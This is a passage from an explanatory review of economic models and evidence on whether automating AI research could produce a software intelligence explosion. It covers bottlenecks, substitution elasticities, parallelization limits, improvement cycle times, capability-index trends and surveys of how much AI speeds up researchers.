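Most of these estimates cover what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research. Tadepalli asks whether progress could accelerate while people still do part of the work. In his model, progress accelerates only if both efficiency (research per unit of computing power) and capability (the share of research tasks AI can do) improve fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster and faster but has to wait for people to do the rest. The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how far extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. Even with unlimited computing power, research cannot exceed:

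Maximum research = human research effort / (share of tasks only people can do)^(1/(1−σ))

With Tadepalli's value for σ of 0.61, AI that can do half of the tasks raises the maximum to about six times what the people could do alone, and AI that can do 90% raises it to about 370 times. Research can therefore keep accelerating only if the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking quickly.

If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Total research can't exceed the combined work of the people and the AI systems. For example, if the chips supply as much work as the people do, research can at most double, however many tasks AI learns to do. More efficient software is the only way to add AI researchers without adding chips.

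Tadepalli expresses the conditions as two returns, both of which must be above 1:

Efficiency return = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Capability return = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / ((1−σ) × growth rate of research effort)

The efficiency return is the r of 1.07 in the table of estimates. The capability return is 3.45, so capability appears to be improving more than fast enough. Tadepalli calculated the capability return from the growing length of the tasks AI can complete and from data on how long research and software tasks take people. He infers that each time that length doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

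The 60% figure is uncertain because it comes from 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, the figure would be 30%, which would reduce the capability return to about 1.4. The condition would still hold, but by a much smaller margin.

To see how the uncertainties combine, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random sets of values for the six inputs from the ranges he considered plausible. The efficiency condition held in 56% of the draws and the capability condition in 85%. Both held in 49% of the draws, and these are the cases that lead to a software intelligence explosion. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not.

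The 49% figure is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. He warns that it is not the probability of an explosion, and he considers the data too noisy and too focused on the past to support a precise probability.

The choice of sources for efficiency growth matters most. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the cost of using downloadable models and a sixth each to pretraining, computer vision and the gains of 9% a year that do not depend on scale. Leaving out the last of these would raise the efficiency return from 1.07 to about 1.26. He leaves out the sixfold and tenfold estimates, either of which would put the return above 2. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

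The model also omits computing power for experiments, which could make an explosion look easier than it is. But the model could also make an explosion look harder than it is, because it treats an AI's ability to choose research directions better than any human as only a gain in efficiency.

In the simulation, knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. AI companies could calculate that rate for their own systems from their training records. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish it, along with how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI researchers.

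## Bottlenecks that slow growth

Estimates of r show how much progress more research produces, but they are little help in predicting what happens when one part of research grows a thousandfold and the rest stays the same. Millions of AI researchers might have to share one stock of chips for their experiments, or wait for the same training runs. A bottleneck like this can keep progress from accelerating even when r is above 1.

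### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit on how much parallel processors can speed up a program. If a program takes ten hours and nine of them become instant, it still takes one hour. It runs ten times faster, and no further improvement to the other nine-tenths of the work makes much difference. In general:

Speed-up = 1 / (share of work left unchanged + share of work sped up / factor by which it speeds up)

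Most of the gain comes from the first speed-ups. If nine-tenths of the work runs only ten times faster, the whole program runs 5.3 times faster. A thousandfold speed-up is possible only if at least 99.9% of the work gets faster.

Thorstad bases his argument about bottlenecks on this arithmetic, which he credits to the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. He argues that a bottleneck can arise unless every part of the process speeds up at once, and that some parts, such as building factories, will not become thousands of times faster overnight.

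The limit of ten applies only while the slow share stays at a tenth. If the slow share falls to a hundredth, the limit rises to a hundred. The law also assumes that doing more of the fast work can't make up for doing less of the slow work. Sometimes it can, as when a researcher thinks harder about which experiments to run and so needs fewer.

### How well one input replaces another

Economists measure this kind of replacement with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose that research needs researchers and experiments, and that the two have equal weight:

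Output = (½ × researchers^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × experiments^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The table shows how much output grows if the number of researchers rises and the number of experiments does not.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | no gain | no gain |
| 0.3 | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2-fold | 2-fold |
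| 0.8 | 2.7-fold | 8-fold | 16-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 32-fold | unlimited |
| 2 | 4.3-fold | 266-fold | unlimited |

When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling that depends heavily on σ. At σ = 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a program in which half of the work gets faster. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of researchers and experiments, and output has no ceiling.

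The economist William Baumol described the same problem for whole economies in the 1960s. A string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes to play as it did in Beethoven's time. As factories became more productive, wages rose across the economy, so concerts became more expensive compared with manufactured goods. An economy that improves rapidly at making things therefore spends a growing share of its income on whatever it can't improve. Jones (2025) concludes in a set of lecture slides that growth is limited by work that is essential but hard to improve.

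Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this idea to AI in a 2017 paper. They treated AI as the latest stage of more than two centuries of automation, from textile looms to computers, and showed that a few tasks that machines can't do might hold back growth even when machines do everything else. They also found that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

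### Weak links in the American economy

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) measures how much bottlenecks have mattered in the United States. Jones and Tonetti call tasks "weak links" when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, because every task is then essential and the scarcest ones limit output. They use a σ of 0.3, partly because a review of earlier studies found that value for how well capital replaces labour. Other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. They treat all these estimates as upper limits, because firms can also respond to high wages by automating new tasks, which makes capital look like a better substitute than it is within a fixed set of tasks.

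Their other evidence is the share of income that goes to computers. If σ were above 1, cheaper computing would lead firms to use so much more of it that its share of income would rise. The share did rise during the internet boom of the late 1990s, from about 3.7% to 4.3%, but then fell to about 3%, even though computing power grew enormously. This supports a σ below 1 for the economy as a whole. But the data mostly predate the recent surge in AI spending, and computers that can do whole jobs may replace labour better than earlier ones did.

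Jones and Tonetti find that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, the country would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. Better machines alone would have helped little, because the tasks people still did would have held back output.

This figure depends on an unusual measurement, which Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". They asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years. By its estimates, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If automation was only half as fast, the minimum estimated gap between how quickly machines and people improve falls from 3.6 to 0.1 percentage points a year, which leaves almost no evidence for the result.

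If the measurement is roughly right, it supports both sides. Firms kept automating the tasks that held them back, so a bottleneck need not be permanent. But the economy grew at a fairly steady rate while the share of tasks done by machines rose from a third to four-fifths, so removing bottlenecks kept growth going but did not accelerate it.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed:

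Gain in output = (1 / share of the economy not affected)^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2% if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, and by less if it is 0.3. Cognitive work is an estimated third of the economy. If machines became infinitely good at all of it, output would rise by an estimated 18% at a σ of 0.3, rise by half at 0.5, and more than triple at 0.75. The smallest gains therefore depend on a low σ as well as on the bottleneck itself.

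Finally, they simulate an economy in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. In one version, machines keep improving at their usual rate across the economy. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have.

| | Machines improve as in the past | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 percentage points a year | 9.5 percentage points a year |
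| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Infinite income | not this century | before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Growth accelerates slowly in both versions. In the first, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. For about 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines can eventually do every task or can never do the last 3%. Growth explodes in the second version only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

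The slow start is due partly to bottlenecks and partly to Jones and Tonetti's assumption that β is 3, close to Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the American economy as a whole. With the β of chips or software, growth would accelerate sooner.

Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) concludes that large gains have to wait until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Jones notes that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which ones to invert. The Conversable Economist blog post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites Jones's arguments as reasons to expect only modest growth in the medium term.

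Critics mostly accept that weak links exist but disagree about how long they will last. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to come earlier and therefore predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of the version discussed there. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

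Like Nordhaus's tests, this evidence counts more against an explosion in economic growth than against one in AI research. Many of the economy's weak links, such as caring for elderly patients or rewiring houses, are not part of AI research, though the need to run experiments is.

### Researchers and experiments in AI companies

The only direct estimates of σ for AI research come from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They collected data on staff, pay, computing power and its price at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over that decade, so if companies can easily substitute one for the other, they should have used far more computing per researcher.

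The first version of their analysis estimates this directly:

log(computing per researcher) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of computing)

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, is 2, computing per researcher quadruples when wages double relative to the price of computing. Whitfill and Wu estimated a σ of 2.58, which suggests that AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

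The second version measures experiments by their size relative to the largest AI models, because researchers may have to test an idea in a nearly as large model to find out whether it works in a very large one. The models grew so quickly that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. By this measure, the companies' spending shifted toward experiments as experiments became more expensive, which suggests that researchers were a poor substitute for experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

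Whitfill and Wu repeated both versions with different parts of the data and with another way of calculating the price of computing.

| Data | σ, counting computing power | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different price of computing | 0.89 | −0.13 |

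They describe the results as similar in every case, but the high estimate falls below 1 with the alternative price of computing, and the estimate for 2020 onwards is too imprecise to rule out a value below 1.

The low estimate has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year, although that number is one of the two inputs the analysis is supposed to compare. On the other hand, if the first version was right, adding the size of the largest models should not have changed its estimate of σ, but the estimate changed a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems fair, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*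 describes the wider evidence on computing bottlenecks as mixed.

The answer matters because σ changes the condition for an explosion. With a fixed stock of chips and AI doing all the work of researchers, Whitfill and Wu's conditions, in the notation used for Jones's equation, are:

| σ | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is larger than β, so r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | λ × (weight of researchers) is larger than β |
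| Below 1 | β is negative, so ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition implausible because, if it held, human researchers alone could produce an explosion. But the condition applies only to growth that continues without limit. If σ is below 1, progress can still accelerate for a while, as long as r times the researchers' current share of research effort is above 1. The acceleration is temporary because this share falls as AI researchers multiply and experiments become the scarce input.

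How long this takes depends on the importance of experiments at the start. If σ is 0.5, λ is 1 and β is 0.5, then r is 2. If experiments begin with a weight of 5%, progress speeds up until software is 19 times as efficient, when it is 2.3 times as fast as at the start. It then slows, but stays above its starting rate until software is 361 times as efficient. If experiments begin with a weight of 50%, progress never speeds up. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power already makes up about two-thirds of research spending, so the second case is closer to the present.

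AI researchers might need fewer large experiments if they chose them more carefully, or if they tested ideas in small models and predicted the results for large ones. If a test at a thousandth of the full size were good enough, the same chips could run a thousand times as many tests. But this would raise the number of experiments only once. To keep up with a growing number of researchers, the predictions would have to work from ever smaller models.

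Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, but this doesn't help if researchers always have to test their ideas near the scale of the largest training runs. More efficient software increases the effective scale of those runs, and the experiments have to grow with them, so the same chips can run no more near-frontier experiments than before.

### How many researchers can work at once

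Even with plenty of chips, there may be a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. Jones's equation accounts for duplicated work through λ but sets no such limit. At a λ of 0.5, multiplying the number of researchers by 100 always makes progress 10 times as fast, and multiplying it by a million makes progress 1,000 times as fast.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds it implausible that any number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. With an accurate simulator of the factory, they could run many tests at once, but somebody would first have to build it.

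Trammell therefore adds another input to research, which he calls parallelization technology: the tools and methods for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. One example is the software Anthropic has developed for running teams of AI agents. In this model, the amount of useful research depends on either the researchers and their equipment or the parallelization technology, whichever is scarcer.

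AI research faces this limit for two reasons. First, some steps have to wait for others. More chips allow more training runs at once, but some calculations within a run need the results of earlier ones. Second, researchers have to coordinate. A million AI researchers are useful only if they try different things and learn from one another's results.

There are too many possible models to try them all at once. A model with ten trillion parameters, each either 0 or 1, would have 2 to the power of ten trillion possible versions. Trammell calculates that storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

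What happens after full automation depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

| Improvement in parallelization technology | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the growth in research inputs | The usual condition for an explosion holds |
| Slower than research inputs, but faster than the technology being improved | An explosion still happens, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | Growth may become faster, but does not keep accelerating |

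An r above 1 in past data is therefore still necessary but no longer sufficient for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. Past data can't show where the limit is, because there have never been enough researchers to reach it. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the more important constraint in the past.

AI systems doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, which might raise the limit considerably. But copies of one system tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

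AI researchers could also work on raising the limit, since how to coordinate better is a research question. And they could become more intelligent instead of more numerous, which would avoid part of the problem. Trammell still expects full automation to produce a technological explosion, but thinks the usual evidence on its timing is incomplete. There are hardly any data yet on which of the three cases applies.

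### How long each improvement takes

An AI company has to design, train and deploy a system before that system can help build its successor. Equations for an intelligence explosion usually omit this delay by modelling improvement as continuous, so that every gain immediately helps produce the next. Ord calls the delay the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can approach infinity at a finite date.

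Suppose that ability starts at 1 and its yearly increase equals the square of its current level. If improvement is continuous, ability reaches infinity after one year. If each improvement takes a full year to arrive, ability is 2 after the first year, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and about 3.3 million after the fifth. Growth still accelerates, but ability is finite at every date because only a finite number of cycles fit into any period.

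Ord proves that ability reaches infinity at a finite date only under two conditions:

- The lengths of all future cycles add up to a finite time.
- The improvements add up to an unlimited total.

The first condition requires cycles to get shorter quickly enough. Halving their length each time is enough, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. But if the first cycle takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and the fourth a quarter, the total time grows without limit, and ability never reaches infinity however much each cycle adds. The improvements don't have to get larger, because if infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time, each one only has to add the same small amount.

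Very short cycles seem unlikely for the improvements that matter most. Ord estimates that rewriting the software that surrounds an AI model takes seconds, designing a better training process takes months, and replacing today's chipmaking machines could take decades. The fast cycles probably run out of improvements soon unless the slow ones advance too. Each cycle may get much faster, but it probably has a minimum length.

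If each improvement cycle raises ability by a fixed percentage, the growth rate rises as the cycles get shorter. If the cycles have a minimum length, growth would become exponential once they reach it, still rapid but no longer at a rising rate. Ord considers this plausible, and expects growth to level off later as AI approaches some upper limit.

Ability could grow a great deal before cycles reached their minimum length. Suppose each cycle doubles ability, the first takes a year, and each later one is 20% shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. The first eleven cycles take about four and a half years and raise ability roughly 2,000-fold. After that, the growth rate stops rising, but ability still doubles every month.

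Ord's result is therefore a good argument against taking Bostrom's curve literally after its first few doublings, though Bostrom did not mean it to be read that way. It is a weaker argument against the singularity hypothesis, which requires acceleration to last only through several orders of magnitude. A quantity that grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on never becomes infinite on any date, but it is more than a thousand times larger after 14 months. Ord also warns that simply making AI research ten times as fast could be dangerous, because each year would then bring a decade of progress.

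### Whether a single bottleneck is enough

Thorstad argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, but in his summary he says that one would be enough to "halt an intelligence explosion". The first claim is true by definition, since a bottleneck is whatever limits the process. The second is much stronger and holds only if nobody can remove the bottleneck, nothing can replace the scarce input, and the limit takes effect early.

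Developers can sometimes remove a bottleneck by automating it. The American economy seems to have done this for decades. In Davidson and colleagues' model, growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Developers therefore don't have to meet Thorstad's demand that every process speed up at once. They can deal with bottlenecks one after another, provided each is small by the time it matters and they deal with it quickly.

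They can also reorganize research around the tasks that remain. Suppose that AI does nine-tenths of research tasks at no cost and that σ is 0.5. If people stay on their old tasks, research output rises tenfold. If the people AI replaced move to the remaining tenth, output rises a hundredfold, because each of those tasks then has ten times as many people. This works only if more people can usefully share the remaining work, which is the limit Trammell describes.

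Cunningham and colleagues show how a bottleneck can allow a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose that training an AI system requires two processes that each use half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. However good that process becomes, training as a whole becomes at most twice as efficient. Some processes are also close to a limit. For example, a program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. If AI were good only at improvements like these, Thorstad would be right that an explosion would soon stop.

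His examples are less convincing for software. He suggests that algorithms and neural networks might be close to the best possible because researchers have worked on them for so long. But the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year, which would be surprising near a limit. His other examples, such as mining materials and building factories, do take time, but they matter less to an intelligence explosion that runs on a fixed stock of chips.

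Experiments are a more plausible bottleneck that could stop a software explosion early. They already use most of the research budget, they can't be copied the way AI researchers can, and if σ is low, AI researchers would have little to do while they waited for results. But if AI can learn enough from small experiments, software might become hundreds of times more efficient before reaching the limit.

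### Experiments that would measure these limits

The most direct way to measure σ would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this would be expensive and suggest two cheaper methods. Companies could run the experiment with AI agents instead of people, or they could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

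The managers' answers would at least show whether σ is above or below 1. Suppose they expected 20% more progress from doubling the researchers, 30% more from doubling the computing power, and 80% more from doubling both. If σ were 1, doubling both would multiply progress by 1.2 × 1.3, or 1.56. The managers' estimate of 1.8 is higher, so σ would be below 1. Managers might guess badly, especially about changes much larger than a doubling.

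Trammell proposes measuring the limit on parallel work by giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem for the same length of time. One suitable problem is reducing the training time of NanoGPT, a small language model that researchers often use for such tests. Every team would start from the same point, so differences in their results would reflect crowding rather than the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If a thousand agents achieved hardly more than a hundred did, the extra agents would mostly be repeating work or getting in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the limit can rise.

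Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report how long their improvement cycles take, especially for initial training and for later training on problems with checkable answers. Reports over time would show whether the cycles are still getting shorter or are approaching a minimum.

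## AI progress so far and the speed-up inside AI companies

AI companies have not yet published experiments like these, but researchers can look for a feedback loop in two other ways. They can check whether AI systems have been improving at a rising rate, or measure how much current systems help the people who build the next ones. The first approach depends on how they measure AI ability, which is also the subject of Thorstad's last reason for doubt.

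### Computing power and performance

Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He writes that exponential growth in computing power has produced linear gains at best on almost any measure of performance. If this pattern holds, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow much faster than exponentially.

Much of his evidence comes from one study, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which compared computing power with performance in five fields.

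| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power |
|---|---|
| Chess | 242 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results |
| Go | 246 Elo points |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale of how well a predicted shape matches the real molecule |
| Weather | One-third of a degree in three-day forecasts |
| Oil exploration | 43 percentage points in the share of BP's wells that succeed |

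Chess shows why the gains are so small. A program looks ahead through possible moves, and the number of positions multiplies with each move. With ten possible moves at each turn, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means checking a million. A hundred times the computing power therefore lets the program look only two moves further ahead.

Thompson and colleagues find that computing power accounts for 49% to 94% of the improvement, depending on the field. In chess the figure is 88%, which leaves 12% for better algorithms and everything else. That split is hard to trust, because algorithms and computers improved over the same decades and a statistical analysis can easily credit one with the effect of the other. The paper cites a finding that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played as well as Garry Kasparov, then the world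 champion. IBM needed a supercomputer to beat him a few years later. Better software can evidently replace a lot of hardware, which a software intelligence explosion requires.

### Why the answer depends on the scale

Whether the gains count as linear also depends on the units, because the same record is linear in Elo points and exponential in odds. A player with a 400-point Elo lead should score ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a 242-point lead means a ratio of about four to one. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore multiplies a chess program's odds against a fixed opponent by about four, and eight such increases multiply them by about 70,000.

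Some of the other scales have limits, so they could never show lasting exponential growth. A forecast's error can't fall below zero, and a success rate can't go above 100%, so a tenfold increase in computing could raise BP's success rate by 43 percentage points at most twice.

Thorstad expects the objection that these measures track intelligence poorly, and invites defenders of the hypothesis to propose others that show consistent exponential growth. He knew of no plausible candidate when he wrote. A year later METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published one called the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes half the time. METR finds that the time horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025 (a factor of 3.6 a year), and every 131 days since 2023 (a factor of 6.9 a year).

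The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, shows a different pattern for many of the same AI systems. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch AI's data that a system gains about 6.5 points each time its training computation grows 2.7-fold, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase. On this scale, Thorstad is right that exponential growth in computing produces linear growth in ability. But the ECI resembles Elo in that equal increases in score multiply the odds of solving a given problem by a constant factor.

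An explosive rise in time horizons could reflect an ordinary gain in reliability. If an AI became so reliable that its success rate no longer fell as tasks got longer, its time horizon would be infinite even though its ability was still finite.

Thorstad's argument is a good reason not to infer a thousandfold gain in intelligence from a thousandfold gain in computing, and it counts against Chalmers's proportionality thesis. But it does not settle whether progress can accelerate. That depends on how much more research an AI system can do after a given improvement in its software, which is the same whether one measures ability on the ECI or on any other scale.

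### Whether AI progress has accelerated

On a scale like the ECI, a straight line represents steady progress. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year.

| Record holder | Release | ECI |
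|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

In a separate analysis going back to 2021, Epoch AI estimates that ECI scores rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards, but warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. It also estimates that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch AI links both changes to reasoning models, though the first reasoning model appeared five months after the estimated change in the ECI. Either that date is imprecise or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

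The most careful test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fits eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It then tests how well each curve predicts results that were not used to fit it, usually up to six months ahead. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures (the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests). Two separate straight lines described this progress best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast.

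The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting developers have not trained them for. The data from before reasoning models appeared also cover only about a year, so a change in pace would be hard to detect.

Two straight lines describe a single change of pace, whereas the singularity hypothesis requires the pace to keep rising. However, several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well, so the data up to early 2026 can't distinguish one jump from continuing acceleration. The three positive results are also less independent than they look, because all of them depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up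 as much.

The newest record is some evidence of continuing acceleration. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the ECI, well above the earlier trend. The record had risen by 11.5 points in the five months since Claude Fable 5, about twice the usual pace. The rise would still be faster than the trend if the older model's score were at the top of its margin of error (165.8). But a few releases are weak evidence of a new trend, because progress on the ECI is uneven. Between June and October 2025, the record rose by less than three points. Epoch AI also recalculates the scores as new results come in, which makes small differences between old and new figures unreliable.

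### How much of the progress came from more staff and chips

AI progress could speed up without any feedback loop, just because companies hire more people and buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether an acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning it would continue even if the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stopped growing. Nobody has observed AI progress under those conditions. Total staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the computation used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

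These inputs seem enough to explain the usual pace since 2024. If training computation grows four- to fivefold a year and software efficiency triples, the combined effect is that of 12 to 15 times as much computation. At 6.5 points for each factor of 2.7, the ECI should then rise by 16 to 18 points a year, and it actually rose by 14. The slower progress before 2024 is harder to explain this way, perhaps because developers had not yet learned how to make the most of their computing power in mathematics and programming.

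By the same arithmetic, the jump to 174 corresponds to a sixfold increase in computation over five months, while these trends predict only a threefold increase. The difference might come from an unusually large training run, a lucky discovery or help from AI, and outsiders can't tell which without knowing how Anthropic trained the model.

### How much AI helps researchers

The best-known controlled experiment found that AI made programmers slower. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly chose for each task whether they could use AI. With AI, the developers took 19% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

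Random assignment makes METR's study stronger evidence than any survey, but the study covers few people and an unusual kind of work. The developers already knew their large codebases in detail, which left less for an AI to add. The models are also far out of date. The ECI record has risen by about 30 points since the study, twice the gap between GPT-4 and the best models the developers used. Skilled people also misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points, which is a more durable finding.

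Most later figures come from people's judgments of their own work. According to Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers in a METR survey published in May 2026 estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive as they would be without it. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports that a typical respondent among 130 Anthropic employees estimated producing about four times as much with AI. Anthropic's engineers were also adding about eight times as much code a day to the company's systems as in 2024. Anthropic warns that both numbers probably overstate the gain.

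Employees of an AI company may be unusually enthusiastic about its product, so their estimates of how much it speeds up their work may be too high. AI also makes it easy to do things that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, such as making a nicer chart or building a tool for a single experiment, so someone who does four times as much as before may make much less than four times as much progress. Lines of code are an even worse measure of progress, because AI-written code can be longer than it needs to be.

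Tests of whole research tasks avoid some of these problems. Business Standard describes a case in which Anthropic gave its AI agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had made modest progress in about a week. The agents came close to solving it after a combined 800 hours of work, although people had chosen the problem.

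Anthropic has also compared AI with its researchers at choosing the next step in a project. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, while models released in 2025 did so half the time. AI systems beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but they are weaker at debugging and often fail to find the cause of a complicated fault. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

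### Whether the help is large enough

Cunningham and colleagues combine these figures with estimates of the return to research to check whether the feedback loop can sustain itself. Their condition is that the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

r × (growth in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points gained per unit of growth in software efficiency)

They take r to be 1 and the last term to be 6.5, so research effort has to grow by 1/6.5, or about 15% (continuously compounded), for each ECI point. A tenfold gain in software efficiency adds about 15 ECI points, and with an r of 1 the loop sustains itself only if those 15 points raise research effort more than tenfold.

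To estimate the actual effect, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no net help at the start of this period, in line with METR's experiment, and a fourfold gain at the end, as Anthropic's staff reported. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The gain would have had to be about twelvefold to reach the threshold.

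Cunningham and colleagues think 9% is very likely too high. Surveys have problems, and researchers' work is also only part of research effort. If people account for a third of that effort and computing power for the rest, as Ho and Whitfill's estimate suggests, making people four times as productive raises research effort by only about 60%. The table applies the same calculation to the range of survey answers.

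| Gain in people's output | Growth per ECI point if research effort rises equally | Growth per ECI point if people are a third of research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.7% |
| 2-fold | 4% | 1.4% |
| 4-fold | 9% | 3% |
| Needed for a self-sustaining loop | 15% | 15% |

The loop in the last column is about five times too weak to sustain itself with the fourfold gain, and about eleven times too weak with the twofold gain. In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, the writer Ramez Naam similarly estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. He still expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

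A second method does not rely on surveys. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a one-point gain on the ECI may be worth about 15% to 30% more computing power for running AI researchers. The effect on total research effort depends on how much of the research budget goes to running AI researchers. If the share were 10%, each point would add between 1.5% and 3%. Reaching the threshold would take at least half the budget, and at the low end of the range even all of it would not be enough. The companies have published almost nothing about this share, and the 15% to 30% estimate comes partly from a 2023 study.

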